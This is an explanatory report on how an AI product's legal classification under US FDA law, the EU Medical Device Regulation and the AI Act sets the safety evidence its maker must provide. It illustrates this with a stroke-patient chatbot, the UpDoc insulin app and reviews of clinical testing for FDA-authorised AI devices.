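# How an AI System's Regulatory Category Determines Its Safety Evidence Burden

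## What a legal category decides about the evidence for an AI system

An AI system's regulatory category is the legal class of product it belongs to, such as medical device, consumer software, research prototype or general-purpose AI model. The category largely determines the system's safety evidence burden, which is what a developer must show about safety, by what kind of study, to whom, when, and how often the evidence must be renewed. In the United States and the European Union, the same software can be subject to a clinical study, a duty to keep documents or no prior review, depending on how the law classifies it.

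A chatbot for stroke patients at home shows how much the required evidence can vary by legal category. *Reaching the last mile* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) analysed one that answers health questions, encourages patients to follow medical advice and collects questionnaires with which a hospital tracks their recovery. Suppose that its maker builds it on a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. If the maker offers the chatbot to guide patients' treatment, EU law treats it as a medical device, and the maker needs clinical evidence and a review by a notified body, an organisation that an EU country designates to check products against EU safety law. Much the same software, offered to the general public as a well-being app without medical claims, needs no such review, though the maker must obey data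 protection law and tell users that they are talking to an AI. Researchers still testing a prototype often work under the approval of an ethics committee instead of device law. The company that trained the underlying model has separate duties under EU law, which apply whether or not the model is used in a chatbot for stroke patients.

### The three main bodies of law

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. According to the FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*, the agency has assigned about 1,700 generic types of device to Class I, II or III, with the riskiest in Class III. The United States has no general AI statute that would cover health software outside the definition of a device.

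The European counterpart is *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation or MDR. It sorts devices into four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers certify Class I software themselves, and notified bodies, rather than a central agency, review the rest, more deeply as the class rises.

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies across sectors, in addition to the MDR. It bans a few practices, imposes a full set of safety requirements on "high-risk" systems, requires transparency from most chatbots and leaves the rest alone. As Marsfeldt and colleagues explain, an AI system that is a medical device of Class IIa or above automatically counts as high-risk. This has little effect for now because the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements for AI in regulated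 products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. Until then, the MDR alone determines most of the safety evidence for a stroke chatbot sold as a medical device.

### Five questions about evidence

"Safety evidence burden" bundles together duties that can vary independently. It is easier to compare categories if one asks five separate questions.

1. What must the developer show? The MDR requires safety and clinical effectiveness. The AI Act's transparency duty for ordinary chatbots concerns neither; users only have to know that they are dealing with an AI.
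2. By what kind of study? For a Class I device in the EU, published literature may be enough. From Class IIa upwards the maker must supply clinical evidence.
3. To whom? The maker may keep the file and certify its own product, or it may have to put the file before a notified body or the FDA.
4. Before or after sale? Premarket review means that a regulator or accredited body examines the evidence before anyone may sell the product. Postmarket monitoring means collecting evidence on performance and harm once people use it. The balance between them is unsettled for generative AI: the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August with several possible approaches to postmarket monitoring, and took comments until 19 October.
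5. Who must renew the evidence, and what triggers the renewal? The maker of a Class I chatbot can generally add a feature by updating its own documents, provided that the purpose and class stay the same. A substantial change to a Class IIa chatbot typically sends the maker back to the notified body with more clinical evidence.

A category can be demanding about one duty and lenient about another. For example, the maker of Class I software must maintain comprehensive technical documentation, but no outside body has to read it before the product goes on sale. Calling one category "lighter" than another is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies which of the five duties is reduced.

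### From intended purpose to required evidence

The answers come out of a legal sequence with four steps: intended purpose, qualification, classification, evidence.

Intended purpose is the use for which the developer offers the product. The AI Act's definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, includes the specific context and conditions of use, and refers to the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The MDR defines it similarly, and US law uses the term "intended use". Qualification is the decision whether a law applies to the product. Software qualifies as a device under the MDR if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring or treatment of disease. The US definition of a device, reproduced in the FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*, also depends on what the product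 is for, but Congress has expressly excluded some software functions.

Marsfeldt and colleagues illustrate the point with a wooden stick. In an ice lolly, the stick is a food accessory. If someone sells an identical stick for pressing down the tongue during a mouth examination, it is a medical device, even though a laboratory could not tell the two apart.

US law first determines whether a product qualifies as a medical device, then classifies it by risk. A tongue depressor is a device in the same legal sense as a pacemaker, but the federal regulation, *21 CFR 880.6230*, which the software consultancy Innolitics reprints, puts it in Class I and exempts it from premarket notification. If the maker does not present it as sterile, it is also exempt from most manufacturing-quality rules, though duties about records and complaint files remain. Qualifying as a device therefore places little burden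 on this maker. The burden depends on both steps, and people who argue about whether an AI product "is a medical device" are often arguing about its class.

The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised June 2025) states that the risk of harm to patients or users, including harm from a malfunction, is not a criterion for whether software qualifies as a medical device. The group is a committee of EU member states' representatives. Its guidance does not bind courts, but it follows from the wording of the regulation's definition, which mentions purposes but not dangers. A wrong answer about blood-thinning drugs can injure a stroke patient whatever the maker calls the chatbot, but under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) that possible injury affects the chatbot's class only after a medical purpose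 has brought it under the regulation.

In the EU, a manufacturer classifies its own product by applying general rules. Rule 11, which usually determines the class of software, puts software that informs diagnostic or therapeutic decisions in Class IIa by default. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible decline. In the United States, the manufacturer instead searches the FDA's databases for similar products to find an existing device type that matches its own. Small differences in use can affect the class. For example, a scalpel's intended use is to cut tissue, but a label that adds "for making incisions in the cornea" gives it a narrower indication, which the classification also takes into account. A new kind of chatbot may not match any existing type, and for new devices of low to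 moderate risk the FDA offers a separate route, called De Novo, that creates one.

The class then determines what evidence the maker must provide. Exempt devices can be sold in the United States without FDA review. Other Class I and II devices generally need a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Most Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route.

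### Models, systems, providers and deployers

All of this depends on a product having a purpose and a maker who is responsible for it. Both are harder to establish for a chatbot that runs on another company's model.

EU law deals with the first complication by distinguishing a model from a system. Under recital 97 of the AI Act, a model is an essential component of an AI system but is not a system until someone adds other components, such as a user interface. In the stroke example, the model is the trained network that produces text. The system is the whole product the patient uses, including the model, the chat window, the instructions that steer the model towards stroke care, and perhaps a library of approved medical documents from which it draws answers.

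The Act defines intended purpose only for systems. It defines a general-purpose AI model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and to fit into a variety of later products. Such a model has no single purpose from which the four-step sequence can start, so EU legislators gave it its own category and duties. US device law has no equivalent category. The FDA's August discussion paper discusses "foundation models", a common name for much the same thing, as one of the matters still open.

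The second complication is that an organisation's duties depend on its role. Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. For example, a start-up might buy access to a large company's model, build the stroke chatbot and sell it to a hospital, which gives it to patients when they go home. The large company is then the provider of the model, the start-up is the provider of the system (and its "manufacturer" under the MDR), and the hospital is the deployer. The patient has none of these roles, because the definition of deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. If the hospital instead commissions the chatbot and puts it into service under its own name, the hospital becomes the provider, even if it never charges anyone.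 Most of the duty to produce safety evidence lies with providers, so a branding decision can move that duty from one organisation to another.

The line between model and system is less clear in practice than in the recital. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes the dispute over Clearview AI, a US company that trained a facial recognition system on up to three billion images. When regulators argued that the system violated privacy, the company replied that its algorithm and its database of facial data were separate components, and that the algorithm alone was neutral. Clearview kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Differences in privacy law explain most of that outcome, so the case is weak evidence that the definition affected it. The case does show why a company might want its product assessed in parts.

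### Why legislators use categories

Legal categories have some practical advantages over requiring the same evidence for every AI product or letting regulators decide each case from scratch.

Tying evidence requirements to a legal category makes them more predictable. A developer can estimate the cost of evidence before writing much code by reading the classification rules or searching the FDA's list, and in the United States can pay for a formal answer from the agency through a 513(g) request. Categories also let the effort required vary with risk. EU legislators gave this reason in the preamble to the AI Act, where *Recital 26* calls for rules whose type and content match the intensity and scope of the risks. Congress took a similar approach to medical devices. The FDA's *Regulatory Controls* describes a class as the level of control necessary for "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness.

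Regulators also have limited capacity. The vast majority of AI applications pose no particular risk, according to *Risk levels*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, which gives spam filters and customer-service chatbots as examples. Reviewing them all would take up staff and expertise for little gain in safety. Medical device law has limited reviews for decades. The FDA exempts about 572 device types, or 74% of those in Class I, from premarket notification, which frees its reviewers for other work.

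The argument from risk has a gap, though, because the law considers purpose before risk. Within device law, the evidence burden rises at least roughly with risk. But whether device law applies at all depends on purpose, so two chatbots that can do equal harm may fall on opposite sides of the boundary. Whether this is a serious defect depends on how well purpose predicts harm, and for a wooden stick it predicts harm well enough.

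For AI, the prediction depends on the assumption that a product has an identifiable use that stays the same. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, trace this assumption to the systems policymakers had in mind over the past decade, which developers trained for one defined task, such as scoring credit applicants. An evaluator can test such a system on data held back from training, for which the right answers are known, and count the errors. The test has a clear target and a bounded range of inputs, and another evaluator can repeat it. General-purpose models have no such target, so evaluators fall back on benchmarks of broad abilities like reasoning. Wang and colleagues argue that these scores are often only tenuously linked to performance on a particular real task.

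This objection applies fully to the model but only partly to the stroke chatbot. The chatbot's maker has chosen a group of patients and a set of functions, and can test the product on the questions that stroke patients tend to ask. But the maker cannot easily hold patients to those questions, because they can type anything into an open text box and the underlying model will usually answer. The chatbot's use can also change over time. A pacemaker remains a pacemaker, as Marsfeldt and colleagues observe, but software can change a great deal after launch, and a chatbot that began by collecting questionnaires may be advising on medication a year later.

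## How a system's intended purpose is established

If a hospital gives patients a chatbot to collect questionnaires and the chatbot ends up advising them on medication, a regulator has to decide which of the two is its intended purpose. US law lets the regulator infer the purpose from almost anything the maker says or does, while EU law starts from the maker's own documents. The two approaches often give the same answer, because a company that wants to sell a medical product usually says so. They are more likely to differ when a maker disclaims a use that its product plainly invites.

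### The legal tests

Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product can be a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or any function of the body. *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), a regulation in the government's online code (eCFR), refers to the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. Regulators and courts therefore infer intent from the firm's statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which the firm distributes it, rather than from what its managers privately had in mind.

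If a firm learns that doctors are using its device in ways the FDA has not authorised, that knowledge alone does not give the device a new intended use. The FDA added this protection in 2021, when it also deleted an older sentence that required manufacturers to supply labelling for unapproved uses they knew about. Its explanation in the Federal Register (2021) shows that the protection is narrow, because knowledge still counts when other evidence also supports a new intended use. The protection also covers only products already lawfully marketed for at least one medical use, and it mentions only use by healthcare providers.

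Suppose the maker of a well-being chatbot learns from its logs that stroke patients are asking about blood thinners. The maker cannot invoke the protection against having a medical purpose inferred from knowledge alone, because it never marketed the product as a device and because the users are patients. Whether that knowledge would be enough to prove a medical purpose is an open question, but the FDA could use it as evidence.

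The EU definitions give more weight to the maker's own documents, which under the MDR include the label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. The AI Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside the intended purpose that ordinary human behaviour makes likely. The provider of a high-risk system must manage the risks of such misuse, but as the Act is worded, the misuse does not itself make a system high-risk.

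In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applied a similar test to large language models, the networks that generate a chatbot's text. According to the MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), a model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer directs it only to general purposes and makes no medical claims. It is likely to qualify as a device if someone develops, adapts or directs it for a medical purpose, or claims that it can be used for one. The agency added that developers are not exempt from the device requirements because they find them hard to meet.

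The evidence regulators consult also depends on when they look. Before a device goes on sale, the FDA typically works from the maker's submission, especially its draft labelling, according to the FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* (2017). Once it is on sale, the FDA may draw on much wider evidence. A maker that believes its chatbot is not a device sends in no submission, so the FDA may not examine the product's purpose until people are using it.

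### What counts as evidence of purpose

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, discuss several kinds of evidence. They interpret the AI Act and do not bind courts. According to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, an article by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have published the final version yet. The draft affects a chatbot that is already a medical device only indirectly, because the AI Act builds on the MDR's classification and does not change it.

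**Claims and advertising.** A seller's claims can be enough by themselves to establish that a product is intended as a drug or device. In 1963 a US court treated honey as a drug because its seller promoted it as a cure for various diseases. A product with a real effect on the body can also be a drug or device even if nobody advertises it as one. Industry groups urged the FDA to count only promotional claims as evidence of intended use. The agency replied in the Federal Register that the statute uses the word "intended", not "claimed". Four dissenting Supreme Court justices had made the same point in 2000, in a case where the majority left the question open.

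**Instructions and terms of use.** The European Commission wants providers to describe a system's functions and intended use unambiguously. It would consider contracts, terms of service and usage policies as well as the instructions. If these present a system as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The provider makes the first assessment, as it does when claiming one of the Act's exemptions from high-risk status, and market surveillance authorities supervise the result.

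A disclaimer helps a maker only when the other evidence agrees with it. A shop in Duluth, Minnesota, sold synthetic drugs as incense and bath salts with the words "not for human consumption". An online seller offered steroids and the active ingredients of prescription drugs "for research only". Courts upheld convictions in both cases, which the FDA cites in the Federal Register. Similarly, the European Commission says that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote those uses.

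The American cases are an imperfect guide to software. Most concern substances with a known effect on the body, whose sellers knew why people bought them. A chatbot has no active ingredient for a court to analyse, and the nearest equivalents are probably its hidden instructions, the medical documents it draws on, and logs of what it tells people.

**Product names.** The FDA says a name such as "CardioCalm" may be evidence of a medical use because it implies an effect on a particular organ. The Commission's general principles do not mention names, but their term "product positioning" is broad enough to include them. Names matter a good deal for chatbots. Marsfeldt and colleagues cite a survey in which 59% of 1,055 customised health chatbots presented themselves as medical experts, with titles such as "Doctor" or "Nurse". As of September 2024, none had approval from regulators in the EU, the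 United States or Australia.

**Design and interface.** US law expressly accepts design as evidence of intended purpose. The FDA's examples include a stent whose size suits a different use from the one its maker states. Some companies objected that this would discourage products with several uses, and the agency answered that its longstanding policy had not done so. For dormant software, the agency said it may not review a device function that the maker has locked, but the maker needs any required authorisation before unlocking it. Because design counts as evidence, a screen that asks stroke patients to enter their current drugs and doses could count against a maker that claims to offer only general information. The Commission's general principles refer to a system's "functionalities and capabilities" but do not discuss the interface separately.

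### How design choices change the result

Marsfeldt and colleagues worked out how design affects qualification and class for the stroke chatbot. They used a method called Questions, Options, Criteria, in which designers write down each decision they face, list the options and judge each one against fixed criteria. Two researchers in human–computer interaction drew the questions from their experience building a chatbot for stroke patients in the Czech Republic. They assessed each option against the MDR, EU data protection law and the AI Act. Four legal scholars then reviewed the assessments in three rounds until everyone agreed, and a stroke clinician checked the result for plausibility.

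This work is expert opinion. The reviewers match the paper's author list in number and field, so Marsfeldt and colleagues probably did the review themselves, and the paper reports no regulator's involvement. They warn that regulators and assessors may judge differently. Their ten questions cover three functions.

| Function | Design question | Effect on the legal result |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Is the chatbot for a patient group or the general public? | A specific patient group or a place in clinical care usually makes it a device |
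| | What kinds of question does it handle, and in what role? | Displaying or explaining facts usually stays outside the MDR; clinical advice is generally Class IIa or higher |
| | How directly do its answers guide action? | Case-specific recommendations suggest a medical purpose, and then at least Class IIa |
| | Does it volunteer advice? | Seldom decisive, but adds weight in borderline cases |
| | What data does it use? | The use made of the data matters for the MDR, not the source |
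| | How does it generate answers? | No effect on qualification, but a large one on how hard safety is to prove |
| | What happens when users disclose health details? | Using the details to tailor advice can trigger the MDR |
| Monitoring recovery | What are the collected data for? | Registry research stays outside the MDR; use in a patient's own care brings it in |
| | How does it respond to signs of self-harm? | Ranges from no effect to Class III |
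| Motivating patients | When does encouragement become manipulation? | The AI Act bans manipulation likely to cause significant harm |

The question about patient groups matters more than the others. "Taking a daily walk can improve overall well-being" is wellness advice when a chatbot gives it to the public, but it may be therapy when the chatbot gives it to stroke survivors to help them regain movement. For most of the other questions, the study assumes a chatbot that is neither specific to a disease nor part of clinical care. A chatbot that a hospital gives patients at discharge does not fit that assumption. It is probably a medical device whatever its other features, and the remaining choices mainly affect its class.

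The study compares four roles a chatbot can play. An assistant displays stored information, an educator explains it ("What is aphasia?"), a coach encourages healthy habits, and a clinical expert answers questions such as whether a patient may drink wine while taking stroke medication. The first three can stay outside the MDR if their advice remains general. The clinical expert is generally in Class IIa or above. When a chatbot plays several roles, the riskiest intended role determines its classification. An occasional answer outside the intended roles does not change the classification, but repeated ones may lead a regulator to reassess the product.

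The MDR's definition of intended purpose includes promotional statements, so a maker that advertises its chatbot as an "AI doctor" has supplied evidence of a medical purpose, whatever the software does. This makes it legally doubtful that, as Marsfeldt and colleagues argue, a chatbot marketed this way may still be only an educator if it provides general information.

Personalisation alone does not make a chatbot a medical device. Suppose a patient writes that they are supposed to take their anticoagulants in the morning and asks if that is right. The chatbot can report that the patient's medical record lists noon. If it uses the same data to answer "No, you are supposed to take that at noon", it is correcting the patient's treatment, and the case for calling it a device is stronger.

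This distinction is hard to maintain when patients can type freely. According to the study, a maker might stay outside the MDR if it can guarantee that the chatbot ignores any health details users volunteer. But a language model normally generates each reply from the conversation so far, so a mention of a recent stroke tends to influence later replies. The maker would have to build a specific safeguard to prevent this.

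**Proactivity.** The study rates six triggers for unsolicited advice by how likely each is to bring a chatbot under the MDR. The likelihood is low when everyone gets the same tip of the day, low to moderate when a topic in the conversation or follow-up questions prompt the advice, and moderate when the season or a milestone does. It is high when the chatbot tailors advice to a known condition or predicts a need, for example that a prescription is about to run out. The high ratings seem to come more from the use of personal health information than from the advice being unsolicited.

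The MDR may discourage chatbot makers from adding a protective feature. Some recovery questionnaires for stroke survivors ask about suicidal thoughts. A chatbot that collects the answers only for aggregate research is outside the MDR, and it generally stays outside if its maker adds a standard message with a crisis line. Adding an automatic alert to a clinician makes the chatbot a device, likely in Class IIb, and active crisis counselling may put it in Class III. The maker may therefore face a much larger evidence burden for adding an alert, although stricter treatment has a reason, since a failed alert can leave a patient without help. Removing the questions avoids the problem but could amount to negligence, because stroke survivors have an elevated risk of suicide.

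### The UK workshop on scope

The MHRA considered similar cases on 5 February 2026 at a workshop in its AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators work through problems with medical AI. Delegates from industry, medicine, regulation and academia discussed how to define the scope of a language model's intended purpose and how a maker can show that the product stays within it. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records their views and is not agency policy.

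One case was Nu, a health coach that the company Numan offers as a wellness tool. Numan planned to add explanations of users' own blood test results. Delegates thought Nu might approach the boundary once it interpreted an individual's medical data, or if Numan claimed it could manage, diagnose or treat a condition. The other case, TORTUS, transcribes consultations and drafts clinical notes, and its maker has declared it a Class I device. The delegates discussed when this help with records becomes help with clinical decisions, a change that would probably raise its class. They found no exact threshold for either product.

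They identified words that tend to imply a medical purpose, such as "diagnose", "screen", "disorder" and "syndrome", but accepted that no single word is decisive. Telling someone to walk 10,000 steps is ordinary lifestyle advice, but they thought it could be medical advice if the person is taking obesity medication. Like the FDA, they considered names relevant, and they advised against calling a non-clinical tool a "Clinical Companion".

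Their treatment of the chatbot's own wording is less convincing. They felt that "You have this disease" indicates a device and "You may have this disease" does not, because the second leaves the decision to the user. But elsewhere in the same document, the MHRA explains that an indicative diagnosis may be enough to count as direct diagnosis in products used by lay people. A stroke patient who reads "you may be having another stroke" is unlikely to treat it as background information. Also, if hedged wording were enough to avoid qualification as a device, developers could produce it by adding one line to the model's instructions.

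The delegates wanted makers to keep validating the model, its instructions and clinical outcomes together after launch, and to check customer reviews for signs of unintended use. They doubted that patients could recognise when a product had gone beyond its tested scope, and suggested that clinicians and the health system could act as "smoke detectors". They considered simple disclaimers inadequate and preferred technical limits, such as disabling diagnostic answers in a non-clinical tool. They also proposed a published "Disqualification Statement" for products near the boundary, explaining why the product is not a device. The MHRA would not enforce these statements, because its device powers do not cover products that are not devices.

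### Stated purpose or foreseeable use

Behind these details is a disagreement about whether purpose should follow what developers say or what users foreseeably do.

The best argument for relying on the developer's statement is that safety evidence needs a defined target, since no maker can run a clinical study for everything people might type. If foreseeable use were enough to establish intended purpose, nearly every general-purpose chatbot would be a medical device, because people predictably ask them about symptoms. Some commenters on the FDA's rule also argued for predictability on constitutional grounds and asked for clear boundaries. The FDA replied in the Federal Register that courts routinely assess intent and that the law does not require perfect precision.

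The developer writes the statement of intended purpose and benefits when it is narrow. The FDA argues that a test based only on manufacturers' claims would let them avoid regulation by "masking their true intent". It cites a man who sold the active ingredient of a cough suppressant for recreational use. Five customers died in the four months his company operated, and he kept selling after he learned of the first deaths. A sincere statement may also be wrong about a language model because, as the MHRA notes, the manufacturer's intent does not always determine what the model produces.

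In the FDA's cases, however, the sellers wanted the uses they disclaimed. The cases therefore justify looking at all the evidence of what a seller intends, but not a foreseeable-use test, which could hold a company responsible for a use it never sought. This harder case is typical of general chatbots, whereas a company that offers a dedicated service, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, does invite questions about health.

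The European Commission counts high-risk uses that a provider doesn't rule out as part of a system's intended purpose, which brings the test closer to foreseeable use. This fits poorly with the AI Act, which places foreseeable misuse outside the intended purpose, and the EU's Court of Justice could reject it. A provider could also respond by writing more consistent exclusions without changing the software.

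EU law does, however, have a test that depends less on the provider's words. An AI component in a regulated product counts as a "safety component" if its purpose is to prevent harm, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Its purpose is unrelated to safety, but it is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. To apply the failure criterion, an authority looks much more at how the system is built and how it fails than at the provider's marketing. The test applies only to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, so it does not bring a well-being chatbot under the MDR. It leads to high-risk status only if the product needs a third-party assessment.

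It seems better to use the stated purpose to decide what a maker must prove, and all other evidence to check whether the statement is true, than to rely on either alone. US law comes close to this, but it still leaves out general-purpose chatbots whose makers honestly seek no medical use. The workshop delegates warned that, because of this gap, a maker that restricts its chatbot to a validated purpose may lose patients to a general model that will answer anything. They recommended that unregulated models stop giving medical advice, but the MHRA's 2023 position offers no obvious basis for requiring this of a developer that makes no medical claims.

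## The medical device pathway and the evidence it demands

A company that offers a chatbot for a medical purpose must show that the chatbot is safe and that it works. How much evidence it needs depends largely on whether the law requires proof about the product itself or only a comparison with an older one. In the United States, nearly all AI devices have reached the market by comparison, many of them without a clinical study. The EU requires clinical evidence and an outside review for most medical software, and from August 2028 the review will also cover the AI Act's requirements.

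### The three US routes

In a 510(k), named after a section of the device statute, the maker compares a new device with an older one, known as the predicate. To establish substantial equivalence, the maker has to show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The comparison fails if there is no predicate, if the new device has a new intended use, or if its technology raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. According to the FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, the supporting data may include clinical results "as appropriate", so some makers need a clinical study and others do not. A submission without one can still be long. The average submission is more than 1,000 pages, over twice its length in 2009.

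If a low- or moderate-risk device has no predicate, its maker can file a De Novo request, either directly or after the FDA has rejected a 510(k). According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the maker then has to provide evidence that the device's probable benefits outweigh its probable risks, and that legal controls can give reasonable assurance of its safety and effectiveness. These are either general controls, such as registration and truthful labelling, which apply to all devices, or special controls, which are extra requirements for one type of device. The request must include clinical data only "if applicable".

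When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it publishes a summary of the evidence, and later makers can use the device as a predicate, which means comparing their own devices with it. The first company therefore pays much of the cost of proving that a new kind of product is acceptable. If the FDA declines, the device stays in Class III and the company may not sell it.

Premarket approval, the route for most Class III devices, requires independent proof of safety and effectiveness. The FDA's *PMA Clinical Studies* defines both terms. A device is safe if its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. It is effective if it produces clinically significant results in a significant portion of the target population. Evidence of effectiveness must come mainly from well-controlled investigations, in which researchers compare the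 device with no treatment, a dummy device, an established treatment or the recorded history of similar patients. The FDA does not accept isolated case reports or unsupported opinions.

A well-controlled investigation must also use a test device that is standardised in its design and performance. This requirement could be hard to meet for a chatbot that runs on another company's model, because the supplier may update the model during the trial. The chatbot's maker would probably need access to one fixed version until the trial ended.

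Very few AI products have faced that standard. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined all 903 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's public list at the end of August 2024. Of these, 877 had 510(k) clearance, 22 had come through De Novo, two had premarket approval, and two were exempt from the 510(k) requirement. By December 2025 the list had grown to 1,247 devices, about 94% of them with 510(k) clearance, according to *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026).

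The FDA argues that the comparison is proportionate because full proof for lower-risk devices would delay patients' access, and because most types of device on this route have long been used without safety concerns. The agency can also stop manufacturers from relying on a bad predicate, and has done so for 1,758 devices since 1976, 84% of them since 2012.

A long record of safe use is a good reason to trust a new version of a familiar device, but a weaker reason to trust software with a new kind of component. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) object that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of predicates. If nobody tested the first device on patients, later devices can still reach the market by resembling it.

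### UpDoc: a language model in a dose calculator

UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin at home, shows that a product with a language model can pass this comparison. The FDA (2025) received the submission (K253281) on 29 September and cleared it 85 days later, on 23 December. *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), by the law firm McGuireWoods, reports that the company did not announce the clearance until the following June, when it described UpDoc as the first medical device software to use patient-facing large language models.

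The app handles conversation and dosing in separate parts of its software. A clinician first enters a treatment plan, which includes the insulin type, starting and maximum doses, blood glucose target and rules for changing the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by keypad, chat or voice. The dosing part calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules and, by default, changes it by no more than 20% at a time. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

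*The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, reports that the language model handles the conversation, while the dosing logic is a locked algorithm that always gives the same answer to the same inputs. The FDA's published records describe a "Conversation Service" and voice and chat interfaces but do not mention a language model.

UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, an insulin calculator that patients operate with a keypad. Both products are in Class II under a regulation for "predictive pulmonary-function value calculators", which also covers drug dose calculators. The company listed voice and chat entry among the differences, but the FDA found the products substantially equivalent because both calculate the next insulin dose for the same kind of patient under a clinician's prescription.

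The company's summary of its submission states that "No clinical testing was performed", and the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". The FDA based its clearance on software tests, cybersecurity tests and usability studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the tasks most important for safety. It concluded that people could use the app without errors that would compromise safety or treatment, but its summary does not give the number of participants or any error rates. Because a wrong insulin dose can injure someone, the software documentation had to meet the requirements for a "major level of concern". The FDA also authorised a plan for later changes, all of which must keep the dosing logic deterministic.

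This evidence suits the dosing algorithm better than the conversation. Engineers can check a fixed formula against a wide range of inputs and know the right answer each time. A language model might record a spoken glucose reading wrongly, and the formula would then calculate the dose from the wrong number. The dose limits and the automatic lock reduce the possible harm, and the usability studies may have covered such mistakes, but the public record contains no figure for how often they happened.

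Researchers had already tested related technology on patients. DHInsights, a health technology outlet, cites a 2023 paper in *JAMA Network Open* which reported that patients using the technology reached the right dose faster, had better adherence and controlled their blood sugar better than patients receiving standard care. The trial predates the company, and the FDA's records do not list it as evidence for the clearance. The absence of a clinical study from a regulatory file therefore does not prove that none has been done.

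### How many authorised devices had clinical studies

Windecker and colleagues found that many AI devices resemble UpDoc in this respect. In the FDA's public documents for the 903 devices, makers reported a clinical performance study for 505 (56%) and stated that they had done none for 218. The documents for the other 180 do not indicate whether the makers had done one.

Some of the 505 studies were fairly weak. Of the total, 193 were retrospective, meaning the maker ran its software on data collected earlier, such as stored scans. Another 41 followed patients prospectively without randomisation, and 12 were randomised trials. Only 53 of the 903 devices, about 6%, had an identifiably prospective study, though the true number may be higher because the documents did not give the design of the remaining 259 studies.

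Radiology, which accounts for about three-quarters of AI devices, has similar figures. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) reviewed 717 devices with submission documents and found prospective testing for 33 (5%) and clinical testing of some kind for 208 (29%). Makers had tested only 56 devices with a human operator, although most such software is meant to assist one. The paper cites a chest X-ray experiment in which weaker radiologists did not necessarily improve with AI assistance, so the software's accuracy alone may be a poor guide to how well the two work together.

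Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for a more demanding form of evidence, registered trials. Among 1,357 devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, they linked 34 (2.5%) to a registered trial, and four of those trials were retrospective. Three had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to function. The device total is higher than in the FDA's own list because they also used a catalogue from the American College of Radiology.

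The paper's title says "3 actually tested on patient outcomes", which is more than its search method can establish. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials through identifiers on the FDA's summary pages, and searched PubMed by device and manufacturer name. Either search could miss a trial like the one behind UpDoc, which took place before the company existed and does not appear in the device's FDA summary. The low count still indicates how little outcome evidence a clinician or patient can find.

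These figures don't imply that makers broke the rules, since a 510(k) does not generally require a clinical trial. Not every device needs one. For a device that finds fractures on scans, a retrospective test on stored images with known diagnoses can measure accuracy reasonably well. Retrospective testing works less well for a chatbot, because what a patient types next depends on what the chatbot has just told them. Old conversations cannot show how patients would have responded to a new chatbot, so its maker has more reason to run a prospective study.

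All three reviews depend on public summaries, which may leave out tests that the FDA saw. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) screened 1,105 such summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six principles, including fairness between patient groups, robustness to imperfect data and usability. They excluded 586 for lack of relevant evidence and found no evidence on any of the six principles in 128 of the remaining 519. That leaves about 35% of the 1,105 with evidence on at least one principle.

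Salih and colleagues calculate their percentages from the 519, which makes reporting look better than it was. For example, they report that 25% of summaries had evidence on fairness, but the figure is 12% of all 1,105. They found no overall improvement over the five years. They acknowledge that a missing result may mean that a company never ran the test or that it ran the test but didn't publish the result.

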